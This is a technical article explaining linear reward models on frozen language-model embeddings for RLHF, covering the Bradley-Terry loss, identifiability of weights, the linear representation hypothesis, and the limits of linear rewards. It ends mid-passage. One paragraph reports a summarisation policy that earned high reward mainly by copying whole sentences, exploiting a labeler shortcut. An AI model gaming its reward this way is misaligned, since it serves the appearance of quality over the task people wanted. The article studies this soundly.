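# Linear reward models on frozen language model embeddings, and what the linear assumption means for RLHF

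## How a reward model is built from a pretrained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People pick the response they like best from several responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained further to produce responses that score higher. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and it remains one part of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

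Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a much smaller layer that outputs one number. This layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the rest of the network stays fixed during training, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and training changes only the weights. Much of the mathematical theory of RLHF assumes this setup. But developers train the rest of the network too in most working reward models, so theorems that assume fixed features may not hold for those models.

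### Tokens, hidden states and the output layer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(s₁, …, s_k) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(s_k | s₁, …, s_{k−1})

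Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over a very large body of text. To generate text, the model repeatedly samples one token, appends it to the text, and takes the longer text as its next input. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop step by step.

A pretrained language model typically has a few dozen layers between its input tokens and its output probabilities. At each position in the text, the model has a list of d numbers called the hidden state, which each layer updates using the hidden states at that position and earlier ones. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

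The last step uses the output layer (also called the unembedding layer or language-modelling head), which holds one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the layer multiplies that token's row, entry by entry, with the final hidden state and adds up the products. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B in a configuration table, so that model's output layer has 128,256 × 4,096, or about 525 million, weights. All of these weights act on the same vector of 4,096 numbers, so any information that affects the prediction must be present in that vector in a form that weighted sums can pick out.

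### Replacing the output layer with a single score

To turn this network into a reward model, a developer first removes the output layer, leaving the backbone. In Llama 3.1 8B, this deletes the layer's 525 million weights and leaves roughly 7.5 billion. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, the output layer shares its matrix with the table that turns input tokens into vectors, so removing the layer deletes an operation but no weights.

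The developer then joins the prompt x and the response y into one sequence, runs it through the backbone, and reads the final hidden state at the last token. In these models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response. The last token is often a special marker for the end of the text. Because software pads short sequences with dummy tokens to process many at once, the code has to find the last real token.

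The vector at that position is the embedding, φ(x,y), and its d entries are the features. The last component is the linear head, a layer with d weights, θ, and one output.

r(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y) = θ₁φ₁(x,y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x,y)

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the same construction in matrix form, multiplying the d-dimensional representation at the end token by a d × 1 matrix. This head is a vector of d weights, like one row of the language model's output layer. The reward model replaces that layer's 128,256 rows, each of which scored one possible next token, with a single row that scores the whole response.

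The linear head is far smaller than the backbone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. A linear head on that backbone has 4,096 weights, about one for every 1.8 million in the backbone. At two bytes per weight, the head takes up 8 kilobytes and the backbone about 15 gigabytes.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The head starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training usually uses comparisons of which response is better, because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In early experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

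A comparison does not come with a score attached, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i > 0 and assumes that a judge picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the training loss from here in a few lines. Strengths must be positive but scores can be any number, so write p_i = exp(r_i). Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i):

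P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. For a prompt x with chosen response y and rejected response y', the model therefore puts the probability of the observed choice at σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')). Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make all the observed choices together as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product over comparisons into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximisation into minimisation, which leaves this loss for each pair:

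L = −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

If the two responses get equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), which is −0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and −0.88 when it trails by 2. A pair ranked in the wrong order by 2 points therefore has about seven times as much influence on the weight update as a pair ranked in the right order by 2 points.

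Training can widen a reward gap that is too small by changing θ, so that the head weights the features differently, or by changing the backbone, so that the two responses get different features. If the backbone is frozen, training can only change θ.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't change if we add a constant to every score or add an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other responses to that prompt.

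People often disagree about which text is better, so a model of probabilities suits the data better than a model of fixed rankings. In the 2019 experiments, where labelers chose the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, compared with 25% for random guessing. The Bradley-Terry model treats this disagreement as noise around one underlying score.

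### The reward model's place in RLHF

RLHF on language models has three stages, following the pattern set by *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. It starts from a pretrained model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to do what a user wants. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, and note that for many purposes nobody can write down the right objective. In their example, a person can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to state a formula for humour.

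The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. The second stage is reward modelling. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. Many pairs from the same ranking share a response, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

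In the third stage the language model becomes a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. It writes π(y|x), a probability for each response y to prompt x. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the policy towards the ones that score well. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

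where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model from the first stage, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy would rarely have written. The weight β sets the price of moving away; for InstructGPT it was 0.02.

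One of several reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty is that the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that people compared, so human judgements don't support its scores for very different text. Keeping the policy close to the compared text does not fully protect against misleading scores, though. In their summarisation experiments, labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check of accuracy, and the reward model had learned to favour it.

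The whole reward model, including its head and backbone, normally stays fixed during the third stage. The term "frozen backbone" refers more narrowly to a backbone that stays fixed while the reward model is being trained.

### From GPT-2 to current practice

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the linear head to RLHF for language models in 2019. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and an embedding of 1,280 numbers. Because scoring text requires understanding language, they initialized the reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. Labelers picked the best of four texts, so the loss was a softmax over four scores, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a policy that people preferred to the original model 86% of the time.

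The phrase "random linear function" describes the reward only at the start of training, when it was linear in a fixed set of features. The researchers then trained the underlying network too, which changed the features.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the design, adding a randomly initialised linear head to a model already fine-tuned on summaries. InstructGPT's developers likewise described replacing the supervised model's unembedding layer with a projection to a single value, though their final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Other starting points gave similar results. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, because 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training and would have required much more compute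 in the third stage. It predicted the choices of the labelers behind its training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

The design has hardly changed in seven years. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert's default is a small linear head on the hidden state at the last non-padding token, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss for a single pass over the data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor on the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and reports that one pass worked better than longer training. To reward culturally appropriate behaviour, *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts linear heads on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains every weight in both.

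### Training the backbone or freezing it

In common practice, then, the backbone trains along with the head. Some developers do this with fewer resources by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this kind of adapter together with a fully trained linear scoring layer. The adapter still changes what the backbone computes, so φ(x,y) changes during training and, as with full training, the reward is not linear in fixed features.

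The most obvious reason to freeze the backbone is to save computation. With φ fixed, a researcher can compute the embedding of each response once, store it, and never run the large model on that response again. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed training on 10,000 samples plus evaluation on 4,000. A small neural network on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor, even with LoRA. They estimate that experiments scoring hundreds of responses to every prompt can take more than 100 GPU hours with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and about a minute with a small model on stored embeddings. *OR Else* (2026), whose subject is policy optimisation rather than reward modelling, also trains a small head on a frozen Llama 3.2 1B, compressed to 4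 bits per weight.

Both examples have nonlinear rewards, however. Sun and colleagues used small neural networks and decision trees, and the head in *OR Else* has a hidden layer and about a million weights. A linear reward requires both a frozen backbone and a linear head, which are separate design decisions.

Interpretability is another motive. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) fits five independent linear probes to frozen hidden states, one for each dimension of a scoring rubric, so a reader can see five scores and trace each to its own weights. The probes use richer features than usual. At each of six layers, they take the state at the end of the response and an average over the answer's tokens, which gives 30,720 numbers for a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the probes takes so little compute that the procedure allows up to 600 passes over the data, whereas developers training a whole backbone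 typically stop after one.

Theorists freeze the backbone because it makes the mathematics tractable. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take φ to be a known, fixed function, usually obtained by removing the last layer of a pretrained model, and prove their results about θ alone. They explain in a footnote that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis, although InstructGPT's developers could train it further during reward learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take the same approach in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. They work out the estimation problem for a linear reward on given features, and a few paragraphs later describe how practitioners train the whole network end to end.

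## What freezing the embedding does to the reward

When the backbone is frozen, the reward is r(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y), and training adjusts only the d weights in θ, one for each feature of the embedding φ(x,y). The effect of one feature on the reward therefore never depends on the value of another. This restriction is strong, but it makes training simple and lets us work out exactly what a set of comparisons can determine about the reward.

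### Training becomes logistic regression

Take two responses, y and y', to the same prompt x, and suppose an annotator chose y. The gap between their scores is

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = θ · z, where z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y')

The vector z is the feature difference. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gap, the two responses enter it only through z. Over n comparisons the loss is

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−θ · zᵢ))

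Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this is logistic regression on feature differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, and any statistics package can run it.

The regression has no intercept, the constant that logistic regression normally adds to the weighted sum. An intercept would build in a preference for whichever response came first in the pair. The Bradley-Terry model rules that out because swapping the responses reverses the sign of z and must change the probability from p to 1 − p.

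*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses this regression to find the layers of a model where information about preferences appears. Its dataset contains each pair twice, once as chosen minus rejected with the label 1, and once as rejected minus chosen with the label 0. Without an intercept, the mirrored copy contributes the same loss as the original. If the software fits an intercept, the mirroring makes zero its best value.

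For example, let φ(a) = (1, 0), φ(b) = (0, 1) and θ = (2, 0.5). Response a scores 2 and response b scores 0.5. The feature difference is (1, −1), the score gap is 1.5, and the predicted probability that an annotator picks a is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

### What the comparisons determine

The loss is convex in θ, which means that it has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. Its matrix of second derivatives is

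Σᵢ σ(θ · zᵢ) (1 − σ(θ · zᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ

and a sum of this kind has no negative eigenvalues. Gradient descent with sensible step sizes therefore can't get stuck in a poor solution. When the backbone trains too, this guarantee disappears, because the loss is no longer convex in all the weights together.

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every zᵢ to θ, with larger multiples for the pairs that the current weights rank wrongly. So the trained θ is its starting value plus a weighted sum of the training pairs' feature differences. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses the same geometry to trace a bad response back to training data. If the response's embedding lines up closely with the feature differences of some training pairs, those pairs are a likely reason for its high reward.

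Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels in a Bradley-Terry loss. With a linear reward, this can remove a whole part of the embedding. If φ(x,y) = u(x) + v(x,y), then u(x) drops out of z because both responses share the prompt. In the small example, adding (5, 5) to both embeddings raises a's score from 2 to 14.5 and b's from 0.5 to 13, so the gap is still 1.5. The topic or difficulty of a prompt can't affect a prediction through u(x), but it can through features that combine the prompt with the response, such as whether the answer is in the same language as the question.

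Comparisons also give no information about directions in which no training pair differs. With only the pair a and b to learn from, θ = (2 + t, 0.5 + t) gives a gap of 1.5 for every number t, so all these weight vectors fit the data equally well. But they can rank other responses differently. A third response c with φ(c) = (1, 1) scores 2.5 under θ = (2, 0.5), which is higher than a's score. Under θ = (0.75, −0.75), c scores 0 and a scores 0.75.

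A unique answer requires an added convention. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero, which picks (0.75, −0.75) here. Their rule is most natural when each response has its own feature, because adding the same amount to every weight then shifts all the scores equally. If a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, this shift is the only thing left undetermined. In an embedding, the undetermined directions can be any directions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight.

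With n comparisons, the feature differences span at most n directions. A 4,096-dimensional embedding therefore needs at least 4,096 comparisons before the data can single out one θ, and more if some differences are linear combinations of others. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) note that when prompts have limited variety, feature vectors typically lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the embedding space. If the features don't span the space, nobody can recover the true θ exactly. Li and colleagues reach this conclusion for a learner that sees true rewards directly, so the problem isn't limited to comparisons. They therefore judge an estimate by how good the resulting policy is, instead of by how close it is to the true θ.

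The components of θ in the undetermined directions depend on how the head is trained. The training pairs give no gradient in those directions, so plain gradient descent leaves these components at their random initial values, while a penalty on the length of θ pushes them to zero. The choice doesn't matter if the responses scored later differ only in directions that the training pairs covered, but a policy optimised for high scores may well produce responses that differ in other directions.

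The direction of θ alone determines how a linear reward ranks responses, while its length determines how confident the predictions are. In the small example, doubling θ to (4, 1) keeps a ahead of b but widens the gap to 3, which raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95. Disagreement among annotators keeps the best length finite. If 82 out of 100 annotators pick a, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. If all 100 pick a, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

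*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) handles cases where the loss has no minimum by accepting any ranking that comes from weights arbitrarily close to optimal. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes disagreement among annotators as implicitly limiting the length of θ. When some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss contains a term for each order, and together these terms penalise a large gap between the rewards of a and b in either direction.

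In practice, the training loss can lack a minimum when the dataset is small. If the n feature differences are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, some θ ranks every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty on the weights or early stopping, the weights then grow without limit and the predictions approach certainty. Theorems usually avoid this problem by assuming that the length of θ is at most some constant B.

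The length matters again when we train a policy against the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty, so an overconfident reward model acts like a weaker penalty. Li and colleagues use this equivalence to set β to 1 by absorbing it into the reward.

Single entries of θ mean little by themselves because the coordinates of the embedding are partly arbitrary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works through the algebra for linear probes, which are linear functions that researchers fit to hidden states to read off some property. If we replace every embedding φ with Aφ + t, where A is an invertible matrix, and replace θ with A⁻ᵀθ, every score gap stays the same. The two embeddings therefore allow the same set of linear rewards, even though the weights look different. A penalty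 on the length of θ penalizes some directions more than others, so the fitted reward then depends on how the embedding is scaled.

### Models that are easy to mistake for a linear reward

The usual reward model trains the backbone too, so its reward is θ · φ_w(x,y), where w are the backbone's weights. After training, this reward is linear in the final embedding, but that fact is of limited use because theorems about linear rewards generally assume φ is fixed before the data arrive, and here training chose φ using the preference data. Training the backbone also allows a far larger set of rewards than freezing it. If a frozen backbone gives two responses the same embedding, every linear reward scores them equally, whereas a trained backbone can learn to separate them.

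Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) start from this gap in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They write that earlier theory mostly assumes fixed, known features and so doesn't address how a network finds useful ones. In their simplified model, the true reward is a nonlinear function of a single hidden direction in the input. Training first turns many of a two-layer network's neurons towards that direction, then freezes the first layer and fits only the output weights. A theory of linear rewards can help explain the second stage, but it takes the features learned in the first as given.

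Putting a small neural network on frozen features also gives a nonlinear reward. If g is the network, the score gap is g(φ(x,y)) − g(φ(x,y')), which depends on both embeddings, not just their difference. Take g(φ) = φ₁², the square of the first feature. Responses a and b from the small example then score 1 and 0. Adding (1, 0) to both embeddings changes the scores to 4 and 1, so the gap grows from 1 to 3. Features of the prompt no longer cancel, so the weight given to each of the response's qualities can vary with the prompt. However, the loss is generally no longer convex.

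Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compared a linear probe with a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately, both on the same frozen model. The linear probe picked the reply that people preferred 61.5% of the time, and the nonlinear network did so 64.9% of the time. A weighted sum apparently misses some of the information about preference in those hidden states. Kirin also wanted to know whether the model stores preference as a property of each reply or as a comparison between the two. A linear probe can't distinguish these accounts, because applying a linear function to the difference between two hidden states gives the same result as applying it to each and subtracting.

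Rewards that are linear in features are much older than language models. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers watch an expert act and try to infer the expert's goals. To model a driver, they might describe each moment by the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the car ahead, then look for the weights that best explain the driving. The mathematics overlaps so much with that of RLHF that Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees for both together. But the designer of a driving model picks a few features because they matter for driving, and can read each weight as the importance of something familiar, whereas the 4,096 features of a language model's embedding are by-products of learning to predict text that nobody picked.

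### Linear in the embedding, nonlinear in the text

A reward that adds up one fixed weight for each word in a review can't score "good" and "not bad" high while scoring "bad" and "not good" low, because "not" would have to lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". If the backbone's dozens of nonlinear layers have already computed whether each phrase is favourable, and some direction in the embedding tracks the result, a linear head only needs to put weight on that direction.

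An experiment with the board game Othello shows how far this can go. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained only on lists of moves. The board position is a complicated function of the moves, since each one flips some of the opponent's discs. Yet linear probes on a middle layer identified with 99% accuracy whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, just as no fixed weight for "not" works in the reviews.

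A linear reward can depend on complex properties of a text, provided the frozen backbone has computed them in a form a linear head can use. If the backbone represents two facts separately but people's preferences depend on a particular combination of them, a linear head may fail even though the embedding contains all the relevant information.

### How theorists justify the assumption

Papers on linear rewards often make two assumptions at once. The first is that the reward model keeps φ fixed and trains only θ, which a developer can ensure by freezing the backbone. The second is that some θ exactly reproduces people's true reward, which is called the realisable case. Freezing the backbone does not make this second assumption true.

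The reasons theorists give are mostly about convenience. Zhu and colleagues fix φ for simplicity, although InstructGPT's developers could train it. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a linear true reward "for a clear presentation" and say that their analysis readily extends to general function classes. The extension relies on standard complexity measures, which they describe as essentially meaning that the reward model has some low-rank structure. It therefore replaces linearity with a looser restriction and doesn't cover every reward a large network could represent. Li and colleagues call the assumption widely used and cite earlier papers that made it.

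Ge and colleagues justify their linear model by saying that it aims to capture how RLHF works in practice. Two years later, several of them took a more cautious view in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The survey notes that developers often train the embedding alongside the last layer, and calls the linear model an "analytically convenient special case" of a restricted family of rewards.

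None of this is a reason to expect people's preferences to be linear in an actual language model's embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy do offer a reason, the linear representation hypothesis, for their simplifying assumption that principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness are directions in a fixed embedding space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. Here is how it could support a linear reward. Suppose that linear functions of the embedding give the helpfulness, accuracy and politeness of a response, so that each quality equals w_k · φ(x,y) for some vector w_k. Suppose also that people trade these qualities off at fixed rates c_k. Then the true reward is

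Σₖ cₖ (wₖ · φ(x,y)) = (Σₖ cₖ wₖ) · φ(x,y)

which is a linear reward with θ = Σₖ cₖ wₖ.

The argument needs both suppositions, but the hypothesis covers only the one about qualities. For example, people may welcome a joke in a wedding toast and dislike it in a letter from a hospital. The rate for humour then changes with the prompt, so no single θ can fit both cases unless the embedding also has a direction for something like "humour that suits the occasion".

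There is plenty of evidence that some relevant qualities are at least approximately linear. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists studies in which probing revealed sentiment, truthfulness, hallucination, refusal, uncertainty and answer accuracy, and reports that pretrained models already encode information about preferences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that networks might favour linear representations because much of their computation is multiplying by matrices and adding constants, and features that lie along directions pass through these operations with little distortion. But it also concludes that the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, is almost certainly false for transformer language models.

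Days of the week are the standard counterexample. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the seven days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to compute which day comes a given number of days after another. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) showed that the representation behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous ring. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

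For a linear reward, the circular arrangement matters more than whether the ring is continuous. A weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates has only one peak and one trough around the circle, so it can't rank Monday and Thursday above all the other days. A reward head might still do this using other features, and Yao and colleagues point out that a circle is compatible with a broader notion of linearity, in which a concept can occupy a plane instead of a single line. A preference for medium-length answers is a more realistic example of something a single direction can't express.

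Finding that one concept is linear is also weak evidence that another is. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only when someone names the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They also distinguish between a linear function being able to read a concept from the hidden state and the model using that concept to produce its output. A reward head needs only the first, so whether adding a vector to the hidden states steers the model's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of whether a reward head can read the concept.

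The embedding also encodes much that has nothing to do with quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model can inherit and amplify these signals if they correlate with people's choices.

Reward heads normally read the last layer, but much of the evidence for linear representations comes from the middle layers. Theoretical arguments for linearity do apply to the last layer, where the language model uses weighted sums to score the next token. Yet in the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, probes and interventions generally worked best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for instance, layer 15 was best for concepts including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Nonlinear representations turned up most often in the last layer, and nobody has yet explained why. A developer can avoid relying on the last layer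 alone by reading several layers at once, as the probes in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* do.

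## Which preferences a linear reward can and cannot express

A linear head can reproduce a set of preferences only if some θ gives the preferred response the higher score in every comparison. This means θ · z > 0 for every comparison, where z is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. For some sets of preferences no such θ exists, and neither more data nor longer training will produce one. With thousands of features, however, a linear head can fit almost any preferences among a modest number of responses.

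### Responses with the same embedding

Two responses with the same embedding get the same reward for every θ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the first and third responses have the same embedding, so the reward model predicts even odds between them. But people in the example choose the first over the third only one time in three. A nonlinear head would also predict even odds, since it would receive the same input for both.

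Exact ties between embeddings should almost never happen in a real language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that if the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, different texts have different final hidden states at the last token. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers can often train a system to recover a model's input text from its output probabilities alone.

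Responses with nearly identical embeddings are a more realistic problem. The score gap between two responses is at most the length of θ times the length of their feature difference. Suppose a long answer and a copy with one wrong digit have embeddings only 0.01 apart. To predict that 90% of people prefer the correct answer, the reward model needs a gap of 2.2, so θ must have a length of at least 220. Weights that large would also exaggerate every other difference between responses along the same direction. A theorem that assumes θ has length at most B excludes these weights if B is less than 220.

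### Equal differences force equal preferences

If two pairs of responses have the same feature difference, so that φ(a) − φ(b) = φ(c) − φ(e), a linear reward gives them the same score gap, because each gap is θ multiplied by that difference. The reward therefore scores a above b exactly when it scores c above e, and it predicts the same preference probability for both pairs, even if they answer different prompts.

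For example, suppose people want short answers to casual questions and long answers to technical ones. Let the embedding have two features, "technical" and "long", each equal to 0 or 1. Replacing a short answer with a long one changes the embedding by (0, 1) for both types of question. The weight on "long" would have to be negative for casual questions and positive for technical ones, which is impossible for a single weight. The weight on "technical" can't help because that feature depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared.

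Adding a third feature, the product technical × long, solves the problem and keeps the reward linear in its features. The product equals 1 only for a long answer to a technical question, so the change from short to long is now (0, 1, 0) for casual questions and (0, 1, 1) for technical ones. With weights of −1 on "long" and 2 on the product, this change lowers the score by 1 for casual questions and raises it by 1 for technical ones.

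Equal feature differences can make a linear reward's predictions wrong even when most people prefer the same kind of answer in both comparisons. If 90% of people prefer the short answer to a casual question and 55% prefer the short answer to a technical one, the two-feature reward must still predict the same percentage for both. With equal numbers of comparisons of each type, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a prediction of 72.5%.

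People who design reward functions by hand commonly defend linear rewards by saying that the features can capture whatever is nonlinear. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) traces this defence to Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning, which argued that linear rewards are generally sufficient for this reason. In the extreme case, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out, an agent with a separate indicator feature for every state can represent any reward function linearly.

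Giving every response its own feature would also allow any reward, but it would be useless for scoring new text, because a response that nobody had compared would have an untrained weight. A reward model can generalise because different responses share weights, but that sharing also creates the conflict between casual and technical questions. With a frozen language model, nobody knows in advance which product to add. Adding the products of all pairs of features, including squares, would add about 8.4 million features to a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

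### An average can never come first

Suppose the embedding of b is a weighted average of the embeddings of other responses:

φ(b) = Σᵢ λᵢ φ(aᵢ), where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

Multiplying by θ gives r(b) = Σᵢ λᵢ r(aᵢ). The score of b is the same weighted average of the scores of the aᵢ, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. No choice of θ can therefore make b strictly best or strictly worst.

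A linear reward whose only feature is length can't rank an answer of middling length first. If people prefer a 150-word answer to answers of 50 and 400 words, a positive weight on length still puts the 400-word answer first, and a negative weight puts the 50-word answer first. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, imagines an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. With two attributes, a painting inside the triangle formed by three others can't come first or last, whatever weights the judge chooses.

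A linear reward can express the preference for 150 words if we add squared length as a second feature. With weights of 300 and −1, an answer of L words scores 300L − L², which peaks at L = 150. The three answers now lie on a parabola when plotted by length and squared length, and no point on a parabola is an average of other points on it. Cover shows that this method works with any number of features. A ranking by distance from an ideal point becomes linear once we add the squared norm of each item's vector as a feature.

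The extra feature allows many more rankings than the two that a reward linear in length alone can produce. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) shows that ranking ten points on a line by closeness to an ideal value can produce 18 different orders if the points are evenly spaced, and up to 46 if they are not.

### One test for every case

Each of these impossibility arguments finds a set of comparisons whose feature differences cancel when added up with suitable weights. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, apply a classical result called Gordan's theorem to show that nothing else can go wrong. Some θ reproduces every preference if and only if there are no weights μᵢ ≥ 0, with at least one of them positive, such that

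Σᵢ μᵢ zᵢ = 0

If θ · zᵢ > 0 for every comparison and the weights μᵢ are nonnegative and not all zero, then θ · (Σᵢ μᵢ zᵢ) is a sum of nonnegative terms with at least one positive, so Σᵢ μᵢ zᵢ can't be zero. Conversely, if no θ satisfies every inequality, then by Gordan's theorem some such weights make Σᵢ μᵢ zᵢ zero.

When two responses have the same embedding, z is already zero. For the casual and technical questions, the differences between preferred and rejected answers are (0, −1) and (0, 1), which sum to zero. A preference for 150 words over both 50 and 400 gives differences of 100 and −250, which cancel when weighted by 5/7 and 2/7.

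A computer can search for θ directly. Ge and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves efficiently. It looks for any θ that satisfies

θ · φ(a) ≥ θ · φ(b) + 1 for every preference of a over b

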